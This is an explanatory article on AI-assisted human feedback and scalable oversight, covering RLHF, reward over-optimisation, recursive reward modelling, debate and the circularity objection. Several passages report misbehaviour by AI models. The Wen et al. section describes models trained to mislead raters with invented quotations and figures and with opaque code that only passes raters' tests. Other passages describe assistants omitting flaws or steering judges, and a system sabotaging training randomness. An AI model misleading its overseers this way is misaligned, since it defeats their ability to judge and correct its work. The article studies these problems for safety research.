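# AI-assisted human feedback on tasks that people cannot easily judge

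## How models learn from human judgments, and where the judgments fail

AI-assisted human feedback is an approach to training AI systems in which people judge a system's work with the help of other AI systems. It extends a method that developers already use widely to train language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers first train a model on large amounts of existing text, then adjust it with human feedback, meaning ratings, comparisons or demonstrations by people. The people who rate and compare outputs, called raters here and labelers, annotators or evaluators in papers, are usually paid contractors. When the second stage of training rewards the model for the kind of output that raters prefer, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

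The method depends on the ratings being right. A rater can tell which of two short summaries is better by reading the original text. But if the work is a long program, an argument in a specialist field or a summary of a whole novel, the rater may approve something wrong because it looks right, and training then pushes the model to produce more work like it. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems on such work scalable oversight. One proposal is to give raters AI assistants that summarise the work, point out its flaws or gather evidence. In a version called recursive reward modelling, each generation of assistants helps train the next. The objection is that a person still makes the final judgment, and that human judgments also shaped the assistants.

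### A summariser trained on comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. The models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by today's standards. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but the procedure has dated much less.

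Reddit users often end a long post with a summary labelled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The team started from about 3 million such posts and kept 123,169 whose summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. The team dropped posts longer than 512 tokens because their models could not take in more. More than half of the remaining posts came from a single forum about relationships. The team first trained the models to imitate the human-written summaries. These "supervised" models were the starting point for everything that followed and the standard of comparison.

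Each rater saw a post with two summaries, chose the better summary, and marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. Before reading the post, they had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, because someone who already knows the story tends to miss ambiguities. Sources of the summaries included the original Reddit users and successive versions of the model. The team collected 64,832 comparisons.

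With these it trained a reward model, a model that predicts which of two outputs a rater would prefer. The reward model takes a post x and a summary y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training adjusts it to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would choose the first summary. Suppose the preferred summary scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the estimate would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would shift the scores much more. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scale has no natural zero. The team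 set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters. The summariser writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the summariser to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Each main run generated and scored a million summaries, about fifteen for every comparison the raters had made, without anyone reading them.

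That is a lot of trust to put in an approximation, and the team added a penalty to keep the summariser close to where it began:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

Here π_new(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write summary y for post x, π_start(y|x) is the probability for the supervised model it started from, and β sets how heavily drift is penalized. If a summary scores 2.0 and the new model is 1,000 times more likely to write it than the supervised model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 6.9. With the team's β of 0.05, the penalty is 0.35 and the reward is 1.65. With a β of 0.35, which one early run used, the penalty would be 2.4 and the reward would be negative. The average of that logarithm over the summaries the new model writes is the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point. The final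 6.7-billion-parameter model ended at a KL divergence of 14.0, so its average penalty was 0.7.

Raters preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger feedback-trained model did better still. Raters gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the human-written summaries and 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size.

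Raters preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries partly because they were longer, though within the permitted limit, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that at equal length, raters would have preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 percentage points less than they did. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model. The team also cautioned that the experiment does not show that comparisons are the best use of raters' time, because they took thousands of hours and nobody spent the same hours writing better examples for the supervised model to imitate.

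The researchers' judgment was the standard for whether a rating was correct. They defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who will read only the summary, trained the raters to apply that definition, and kept checking that they did. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Guessing would give 50%. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

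One published example helps explain why these numbers look low for such a simple task. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and that her bridal party is hard to organise. One summary covered both worries but attributed to her a doubt she had not quite expressed. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. All seven could read the full post, but they weighed accuracy against coverage differently. Using more raters can reduce the effect of such differences. Taking the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, though a majority vote cannot correct an error that every rater makes.

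### Pushing the score too far

The reward models learned the raters' preferences imperfectly. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, while human judges chose it about 76% of the time. The smaller model usually gave the summary of an embarrassing anecdote a higher score when someone added "What should I do?" to it, even though the anecdote's author had not asked for advice. This is probably because most of the training posts came from forums where people do ask for advice.

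Small biases like these matter because the last training step searches for whatever scores well. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of summarisers against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker drift penalties, and asking raters to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the raters' preferences fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose, which is called over-optimisation.

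The summaries at the far end of that series, at a KL divergence of 250, read oddly. A 28-year-old man had written that he would like to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", continued with three question marks and some swearing, and ended with a plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a forgotten password and a flatmate's rent had nearly the same form, including the misspelling. Each summary still conveyed the gist of its post. The failure was easy to find because no rater would take these for good summaries.

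Later work measured how the decline sets in. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) needed far more verdicts than people could supply, so it put a "gold-standard" reward model in the place of the human raters, and followed the gold score as a language model optimised against a second, cheaper reward model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows a curve of the form

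R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on such things as the size of the cheaper reward model and the amount of data behind it. The curve climbs from zero, peaks and falls. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20, and at about 148 the model is back to where it started, all its gains undone.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, using GPT-4 to judge quality, and found that the same formula fitted well. Correcting for length changed the balance between drift and quality but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiment as its closest predecessor and notes that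 the experiment varied the amount of comparison data but did not derive an explicit law for its effect. The number of additional human judgments needed to delay the peak is therefore less settled than the shape of the curve.

Each of these studies checked the reward model against a better judge. The 2020 study used raters who had read the post, and the later ones used a gold-standard model or GPT-4. The peak is visible only because the better judge's ratings show when quality starts to fall. A developer can then strengthen the drift penalty, stop earlier or collect new comparisons. If the raters cannot see the fall, the developer cannot tell from their judgments when to stop.

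### What makes work hard to judge

A Reddit post of at most 512 tokens is a few hundred words of everyday English. A rater can read it in a couple of minutes, remember it while reading a summary of one or two sentences, and check each statement in the summary against it. Following a quarrel between flatmates takes no specialist training. Stiennon and colleagues knew that they had chosen an easy case. They remarked that an inaccurate summary of a news article is easy to notice because one simply has to read the article, and they proposed moving on to tasks that people cannot easily evaluate, with AI systems trained to help in the evaluation.

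A task can be hard to perform but easy to judge, as a crossword is once someone has filled it in. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful definition of "hard to evaluate". It distinguishes the judgment developers want, which might take a panel of experts with no time limit, from the judgment they can collect in practice, usually from one person in a hurry. Work is hard to evaluate to the extent that the two differ. The reward model then adds errors of its own, since it is trained to imitate the judgments developers collect, not the ones they want.

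The most obvious cause of such a gap is length. Nobody can check a summary of a novel against the novel in ten minutes, and a rater who read the whole book would produce one comparison in the time it takes someone comparing summaries of Reddit posts to produce hundreds. OpenAI's later experiment on summarising whole books was designed to address this problem. Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle. A proof or program may fit on one page and still be opaque to a rater without the training, and extra hours do not help much.

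Raters may also lack the facts they need to judge an answer. If it cites a statistic, quotation or source, a made-up one looks the same as a real one unless the rater checks. Other flaws are subtle, such as a program that works on every ordinary input but fails on a rare one, or an argument that assumes one event caused another because it came first. Raters can miss these flaws even when they have all the necessary information and the right training, because nothing on the surface suggests where to look.

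These causes combine in practice. Raters who are short of time take shortcuts, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, flattering or long. A model trained to win approval can then do so by giving its answers these qualities.

### Wrong outputs that raters approve

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training teaches a model to exploit such weaknesses, using two tasks for which they could establish the right answer independently. The first used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Earlier panels of three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answer. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. People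 under no time pressure had written the tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

For the question task, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against two reward models. One imitated human verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they observed how their raters worked. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

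Then people judged 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it, without knowing which was which. The 35 raters for the passages, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the full passage and three minutes. The 10 raters for the programs, who were students of computing or engineering, had ten minutes and could run the code. The team paid more for correct verdicts and had dismissed people who agreed blindly with the model during a trial phase.

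| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last column covers only items the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from how the wrong outputs looked rather than how many there were. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two possible answers is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

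The raters did not put less effort into judging the trained model's output. On the passages, they used their full three minutes in both conditions, and on the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests. The team also trained models with a reward based on the true answers instead of one that imitated human verdicts. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs fooled the raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

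Raters' written reasons show how the outputs influenced their judgments. The model invented quotations both before and after training, but the earlier ones were often irrelevant or supported the other answer, while the later ones fitted its claim. In one case the trained model made up figures for the economic benefit of free access to research, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also contradicted itself less. Its programs were hard to read because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on their own small tests. One such program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the rater easily found its mistake because the code was clear.

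This much-cited result has since drawn serious criticism. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the published code while trying to build on it. Their retrained models gave the same letter as the answer about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The code had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the model in training, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story. Training could therefore make the model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. In the programming task, the code also truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found unreadable.

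Chandna and colleagues re-ran the Chatbot Arena preferences setting, one of the original three. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the whole story. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, which reverses the original finding for that setting.

It leaves some questions open, because they did not repeat the human study or re-run the other two settings. They also tested the newer model with the stories again cut and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. This doesn't fit well with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for that pattern. The older model, or one of their smaller changes, must have contributed.

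The original team replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they had withheld the passage on purpose to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. Their critics point out that the 2024 paper mentions neither choice, while presenting its training as standard practice. The critics have the better case on this point, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a story would show it the story.

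The dispute is about the training, not the human raters' verdicts. The raters had the passage, and in three minutes they approved between 65% and 70% of the trained model's wrong answers on the items in the last column of the table. It is now unclear how often ordinary training produces such outputs, and the effect is probably smaller than the 2024 figures suggest. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that products trained on feedback from their users have already done so. Their repair also depended on the missing information existing and fitting into the reward model's input. Adding more text may not help when the model lacks an expert's knowledge or a fact that nobody has looked up.

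Wen and colleagues also tested an automatic method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a bad output. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write sabotaged code, but it did little better than guessing on their own programming model. They also noted that most experiments with AI assistants for raters had not included subtle, misleading errors like those their raters missed, so good results in those experiments may be weak evidence that an assistant helps when raters need it most.

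## The proposal that AI assistants help people judge difficult work

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind proposed using AI assistants to repair human feedback, two years before OpenAI published its Reddit summariser. They expected reward models to work wherever a person can tell good results from bad, but were concerned about cases where an unaided person cannot, such as machine code, a corporate computer network or a new gene released into an ecosystem. They proposed training the assistants by the same method as the systems they would help people judge, and called this recursive reward modelling.

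### How the recursion works

The developers first use ordinary human feedback to train an agent, A₁, on a task that people can judge unaided. (An agent here is any trained model that acts or produces work.) They choose this task because A₁'s output will help someone judge a harder one.

In the second round, a new agent, A₂, attempts the harder task. Raters use A₁'s reports to judge its work, and their judgments train the reward model for A₂. If A₂'s work is useful for judging an even harder task, A₂ helps the raters judge A₃, and so on. Leike and colleagues thought that in practice it might be better to train all the agents together, perhaps as copies of one model.

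In the 2018 version, the assistant learns a different, narrower task than the agent it helps to judge. Popular accounts sometimes leave this difference unclear. *What is recursive reward modelling*, by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a model that learns to write code and then helps people judge a stronger model's code. An assistant trained only to write code has had no feedback on its ability to explain code or find faults in it.

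*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) describes the same scheme in levels. People can judge level-one tasks reliably on their own. To judge level-two tasks, they need an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. A large program is at level two if a person can confirm each bug that an assistant points out but could not find all the bugs alone. If proving that a bug exists takes a test so complicated that the test may also contain mistakes, judging the test is a level-two task and judging the program is a level-three task.

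### Judging a novel

The 2018 paper's main example is a model that learns to write fantasy novels. Leike and colleagues suggest four kinds of help for raters who cannot read every book in full. They do not say how a person would check each kind of help, so the last column of this table is an illustration of what their procedure would require.

| Assistant | What it reports | How a person could check the report |
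|---|---|---|
| Plot summariser | The main events in order | Read a sample of books in full and compare rival summaries of them |
| Proofreader | Errors of spelling and grammar, with their places | Look at each listed sentence, then read some random pages for errors it missed |
| Character analyst | How each main character changes | Read the scenes it relies on, and a few others with the same character |
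| Prose assessor | Passages that drag or jar | Read those passages and some that it did not mention |

The rater reads the four reports and perhaps a few chapters, then decides which of two novels is better. This overall judgment remains a matter of taste, because a book can have clean grammar and a coherent plot and still be dull.

The time saved comes from reusing the assistants. Suppose that a novel takes ten hours to read and that training the author model requires 10,000 comparisons of two novels each. Unaided raters would need 200,000 hours. If raters instead read the assistants' reports, which take half an hour per novel, the comparisons take 10,000 hours. Training the assistants might require people to read 1,000 novels in full, which adds another 10,000 hours, but the total is still only a tenth of the time unaided raters would need. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio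 depends on how many books people must read before the summariser is reliable on books that nobody has read.

Leike and colleagues argue that each assistance task is simpler than writing a novel, because it covers one aspect, needs much less text and is within the reach of most educated people. This is true of producing the assistance, but raters need the assistance to be easier to judge than the novel, which is doubtful for the plot summary. Anyone checking whether a summary leaves out an important event has to know what happens in the book.

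The reports also have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, training does not discourage the author model from plagiarizing, and may encourage it if copied passages score well for style. To address this risk, Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose a list of aspects to check while another looked for omissions. People would then have to judge whether the list was complete, which is harder for a novel than for a spelling check.

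They compare the arrangement to a company in which each manager, with help from other teams, only has to assess their direct reports. The person giving feedback is involved at every level, but does a smaller share of the total work as levels are added.

### What different kinds of help leave to the person

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which divides up the task itself, whereas novel-reading assistants divide up only the judging. Suppose someone wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The person asks a smaller question, a copy of the model answers it, and after several such exchanges the person composes an answer to the original question. The model then learns to give that final answer directly. In the next round, its copies can handle slightly larger subquestions,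 so the person can handle slightly larger questions. The person decides what to ask and how to combine the answers, and because there is no outside measure of a good answer, the model learns any mistakes in those decisions.

Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on five toy problems. One was to find where an item ends up after as many as 64 repetitions of a fixed shuffle. This problem can be split by finding where the item is halfway through and continuing from there. The model learned all five, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained the standard way, on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while the standard method needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and the team acknowledged that the experiment did not show whether people can split up real problems.

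In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for different answers before a human judge, with a reward for the winner, so that each gains by exposing the other's errors. The judge only has to decide who is right on the points still in dispute, rather than work through the whole question. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones. At the time, the team had run only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits, and they described debate in ordinary language as a proposal. Researchers have since tested ordinary-language debate with people judging answers about texts they had not read.

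A critique is a comment that points out a specific flaw. In Leike's programming example, the assistant identifies the line responsible for a bug and an input that makes the program fail, and the person checks whether the failure is real. Confirming a bug this way is much easier than finding it. The person still decides how much the flaw matters and what to conclude about the rest of the program, which may have other flaws even if every critique is correct.

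Assistants can gather evidence too, such as the passage behind a quotation or the source of a statistic. This helps most when a rater lacks facts rather than time or skill. The rater has to decide whether the source is genuine and reliable, whether it supports the claim, and whether contrary evidence is missing. Wen and colleagues' raters sometimes accepted invented figures as support, so an assistant that adds material raters can't trace could make this problem worse.

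### What has to be true for it to work

Leike and colleagues assumed that a model can learn what a person wants accurately enough from feedback, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it, whether difficulty is measured by labour or by the number of insights required. They noted that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, because anyone can answer "yes" to a hard question, but checking the answer may require solving the problem. They thought the assumption would hold again if the person asked for an explanation, since a good explanation is usually harder to write than to assess.

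Later evidence makes that remedy look weaker. In a study by Wen and colleagues, raters saw an argument for each answer about a passage but still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. The raters were short of time, so this does not refute the assumption, but it means that an explanation helps only if the rater can check it.

The recursion also requires the assistance to be easier to judge than the work it concerns, which is not the case for plans to deal with climate change. Suppose a model proposes a carbon tax that rises until 2040, with the revenue going to new electricity grids. The plan's merits depend on how fast emissions would fall and what would happen to prices and wages. An assistant could forecast all of these, but the forecasts would be hard to judge for the same reason as the plan: a rater would need to know how an economy responds over decades to a policy that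 nobody has tried. Breaking the forecast down by country or industry produces smaller forecasts with the same problem. An assistant could still catch an arithmetical error or a misquoted emissions figure, but it could not help the rater judge the plan's effects, which matter most.

Waiting to see what happens is a poor alternative. Christiano and colleagues also used economic policy as an example of a task beyond human scale, and pointed out that results that take years to arrive are very slow to learn from. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes to shorten the wait by asking a model to predict its own next prediction, then rewarding each prediction by comparing it with the one that follows. Only the last forecast in the chain is compared with the actual outcome. This gives feedback sooner, but the early rewards are only as good as the later forecasts they are based on.

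A third requirement is that errors do not grow from one generation of assistants to the next, and Leike and colleagues left this as an open question. A simple model shows what is at stake. Let e_k be the share of wrong verdicts at level k, and suppose that

e_k = b + a·e_(k−1)

where b is the error that each level adds and a is the extent to which errors at one level cause errors at the next. Take b as 2%, and let the first level have only that error. If a is 0.5, because raters catch many of the assistants' mistakes, the error rate never exceeds 4% however many levels there are. If a is 1.2, it reaches about 15% by the fifth level and continues to climb. The real process is certainly messier, and nobody has measured a for a long chain. Leike and colleagues hoped to keep errors in check with groups of agents, or with agents trained to look for mistakes. If each level can be shown to preserve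 alignment, they argued, the whole chain is sound by the same logic as a proof by induction.

Finally, the assistants have to report what they detect in the work. An assistant might detect a flaw but leave it out because its training rewarded reports that raters liked, or because the flaw is hard to put into words. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) discusses a hypothetical system that predicts biological processes very well but cannot explain its predictions. Such a system could design a drug, but an equally capable assistant could not help people judge whether the drug was safe. Human trials might miss a side effect that took many years to appear.

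### Checking a solution and finding one

The idea that judging is easier than producing has a mathematical counterpart. In the theory of computation, a problem is easy if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that are easy to solve. The class NP contains those where, if the answer is yes, there is a solution that is easy to check. A standard example asks whether a road map allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. With 20 towns there are about 60 million billion possible orders. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but every known method can take exponentially long on bad cases. Checking a proposed trip means following 20 roads. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it.

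Leike and colleagues adapted the comparison from Irving and colleagues. A model proposes a piece of work x, and a person determines whether a condition φ(x) is true, meaning that the work is acceptable. Ordinary human feedback then resembles a search for an x that makes φ(x) true, written ∃x φ(x). With an assistant, the model proposes a plan x, the assistant looks for the most damaging objection y, and the person decides whether the plan survives it. The model succeeds if it does and the assistant succeeds if it does not. An ideal outcome is a plan that survives every possible objection:

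∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The person only has to judge one plan against one objection, without searching through all the possible plans or objections. Each further level of assistants adds another alternation of ∃ and ∀, and as far as anyone knows, problems with more alternations are harder. In the corresponding model of debate, a judge who can perform only easy checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and probably much more.

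The analogy does not extend to the human judge, who gets tired, lacks knowledge and may find a bad argument convincing, whereas φ is a fixed rule that always gives the right verdict. The symbol ∀y also covers every objection, including those that no assistant has thought of. If a real assistant overlooks the decisive flaw, the rater sees the same thing as when there is no flaw. Even if P and NP differ, that means only that some problems are harder to solve than to check, and writing economic policy might not be one of them.

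Leike and colleagues also observed that almost any formal statement that interests mathematicians can be written with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, and took this as a sign that their method could cover a wide range of tasks. But there are many questions of this form that mathematicians cannot settle. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original debate framework assumed an honest debater who could carry out an exponential number of steps, which no real system can do. They designed new forms of debate in which an honest debater can win with a feasible number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can carry out exponentially many. Their theory still does not describe how a human judge behaves.

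### Leike's case and the doubts about it

Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 paper, became the plan's main public advocate. He moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). In 2022 he began a series of essays, and in the first he argued for recursive reward modelling as a way to extend human feedback to tasks that are hard to evaluate. OpenAI's plan from the same year, *Our approach to alignment research*, gave the same reason, with large codebases and scientific papers as examples.

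In a December 2022 essay, Leike set a more modest goal than supervising every possible task. He wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research, or research into making AI systems do what people intend, and have people check its results. Recursive reward modelling would then have to work only up to the level of that research. He accepted that it would not scale indefinitely.

So the argument depends on whether alignment research is easier to judge than to do. Leike thinks it is, partly because the same is true in many other areas. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and customers can compare phones they could not build. His most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper there takes at least 1,000 hours of work and that its reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees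 reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. The actual committees agreed more often than that, and Leike reports that they agreed 94% of the time on accepting the highest-rated papers. But agreement shows that reviewers share a standard, not that the papers are correct, and Leike concedes that the example is mainly about what it takes to get a paper into NeurIPS.

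He also gives counterexamples. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test what is in them without a laboratory, and poor products fill the market. Deliberate deception makes judging harder still. A malicious system could hide a weakness in another model by manipulating only the random numbers used in that model's training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. Reviewers also cannot test a program by running it if they suspect it is dangerous, and in that case writing a new program might be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

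Critics had told Leike that some wrong answers are much harder to refute than to produce. Their example was a false claim that a large number is prime. An opponent might know from a statistical test that the number is not prime but be unable to name a divisor. Leike replied that the assistant could explain the test, and people could accept its result as evidence. When a model relies on something like intuition and can offer no evidence, he proposed rejecting the work. An assistant can point out that evidence is missing even when it cannot tell whether the claim is true. This rule is sound for safety, but it also rejects correct work, and people may have to do those tasks themselves. Leike thought this drawback was acceptable in research. A company selling a product in a competitive market would find it harder to accept.

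Other doubts concern how a laboratory would carry out the plan. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* argues that it requires leaders with an unusually strong security mindset, as well as exceptional information security and safety culture. A reader's comment below Leike's essay warns that if work on alignment always lags behind work on capabilities, a system may become too powerful to control before the help arrives. Leike had anticipated a related objection, that a system able to automate alignment research could automate AI research in general and speed everything up. He replied that other researchers would automate AI research anyway, and that laboratories could then move computing power to alignment whenever it fell behind. That is possible, but it leaves the decision to competing companies.

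### Where the laboratories stand

OpenAI committed heavily to this approach in 2023. It gave a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever four years to work out how to control systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. These details come from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and now works on the same problem at Anthropic.

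Google DeepMind, the successor to the laboratory that produced the 2018 paper, calls this kind of help "amplified oversight". Its 2025 approach to the safety of advanced AI includes amplified oversight as one of the defences against models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. One version combines critiques with opposed advisers. Two copies of a model each learn to point out flaws in the other's work to a human judge, so that if one copy introduces a subtle flaw, the other can explain it.

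Leike has become more hopeful about current models. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he writes that Anthropic's models became much better aligned during 2025, as measured by automated audits in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds alignment improving, though not by enough to match the higher stakes that come with more capable models. But Leike also reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for tasks that are difficult and have no clear standard of success, and made little progress. The team does not know why, but its best guess is that the examples for which it had reliable verdicts were ones where extra reasoning does not help.

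He still expects AI systems to take over much of alignment research, because many parts of it now have measurable results and researchers can still read and understand what the models do. For work that has no good measure, such as deciding which questions are worth pursuing, he suggests training models on examples of good judgment, or letting them try many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments. In a comment under the essay, a reader objects that all of research involves small judgments like these, from how to lay out code to what to plot, and that closely related models will tend to get the same ones wrong. Human scientists catch one another's errors partly because they make different ones. An assistant built from the same model as the system it checks may share that system's errors and so miss them, and repeating an experiment with the same model would not fix this.

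## The circularity objection and the replies to it

AI-assisted feedback relies on human judgment twice. Raters' verdicts train the assistant, and a rater who has read the assistant's advice then gives the verdict that trains another model. Critics object that this is circular. Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. People cannot reliably judge the work on their own.
2. The training signal is still a person's verdict on that work.
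3. The assistant also learned from people's verdicts.
4. Assisted judgment is therefore no better founded than unaided judgment.

A judgment's grounding is whatever gives it a claim to be correct, such as a direct check, an expert's opinion or a proof. Supporters of the proposal accept the three premises but deny that the conclusion follows, because the assistant may have been trained on judgments of easier work. A rater who cannot judge a summary of a 400-page novel may judge a summary of one chapter well, and the assistant may have learned only from judgments of chapter summaries.

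The objection also wrongly assumes that a model can never be more accurate than the verdicts it learned from. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used small language models to label training examples for larger ones. Across 15 language tasks, the small models averaged 79.2% accuracy. The larger models rose from an average of 75.1% to 82.5% after training on those labels, including the wrong ones. A model can learn the general pattern in its labels without copying every error, and can combine that pattern with what it had already learned.

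It has less protection against systematic errors, such as a preference for confident prose. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described an OpenAI experiment of the same design. The larger models clearly outperformed the small models that trained them on ordinary language tasks, but only barely on reward modelling. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will stop working once models become more capable than their raters, though he cautioned that human raters differ from small models.

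### Three worries in one objection

The objection contains three worries, and evidence against one of them may not touch the others.

The most obvious objection is that the assistant itself needs checking. If it writes critiques, raters might reward the ones that sound right. Filan raised this worry with Leike in their 2023 interview. Training could produce good critiques, which make people better judges, who then train even better critics. It could also produce plausible pseudo-critiques and judges who get better at spotting whatever sounds like a flaw. Both outcomes sustain themselves, and the ratings could look equally good in either. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and wanted to measure how often it arises, for example by deliberately training a deceptive model and testing how hard it is to get it past the assisted judges.

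Even a well-trained assistant is sometimes wrong, so it also matters whether the rater can tell good advice from bad. Suppose a rater alone is right 70% of the time and an assistant 90% of the time. A rater who simply copies the assistant adds nothing to its verdicts, even though the rise to 90% looks like a success for assisted judgment. Copying the assistant when it is wrong and the rater alone would have been right is called over-reliance.

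People may also judge whether the method works. If raters say that an assistant was helpful, or approve more of the work they judged with it, those judgments are open to the same doubt as the ones the assistant was meant to improve. In the study by Wen and colleagues, approval rose while accuracy barely changed. A test of assistance therefore needs a standard that does not come from the assisted raters.

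An assistant is trustworthy, as the term is used here, if it reports what it can tell about the work and does not steer the judge to a wrong verdict. It can fail to be trustworthy without saying anything false, for example by listing three small faults in a program and omitting the fatal one. A trustworthy assistant can still be useless if it detects very little. In the interview with Filan, Leike described a way to measure how much an assistant leaves unreported. Researchers train a model to tell sound work from flawed work, then check how often the same model's critiques mention the flaw. If the model recognises 90% of the flawed pieces but its critiques mention the flaw in only 60%, it is detecting many flaws that it does not report. This comparison is little help in detecting steering, since a critique can mention the right flaw and still persuade the judge that it is harmless.

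### Building up from tasks that people can check

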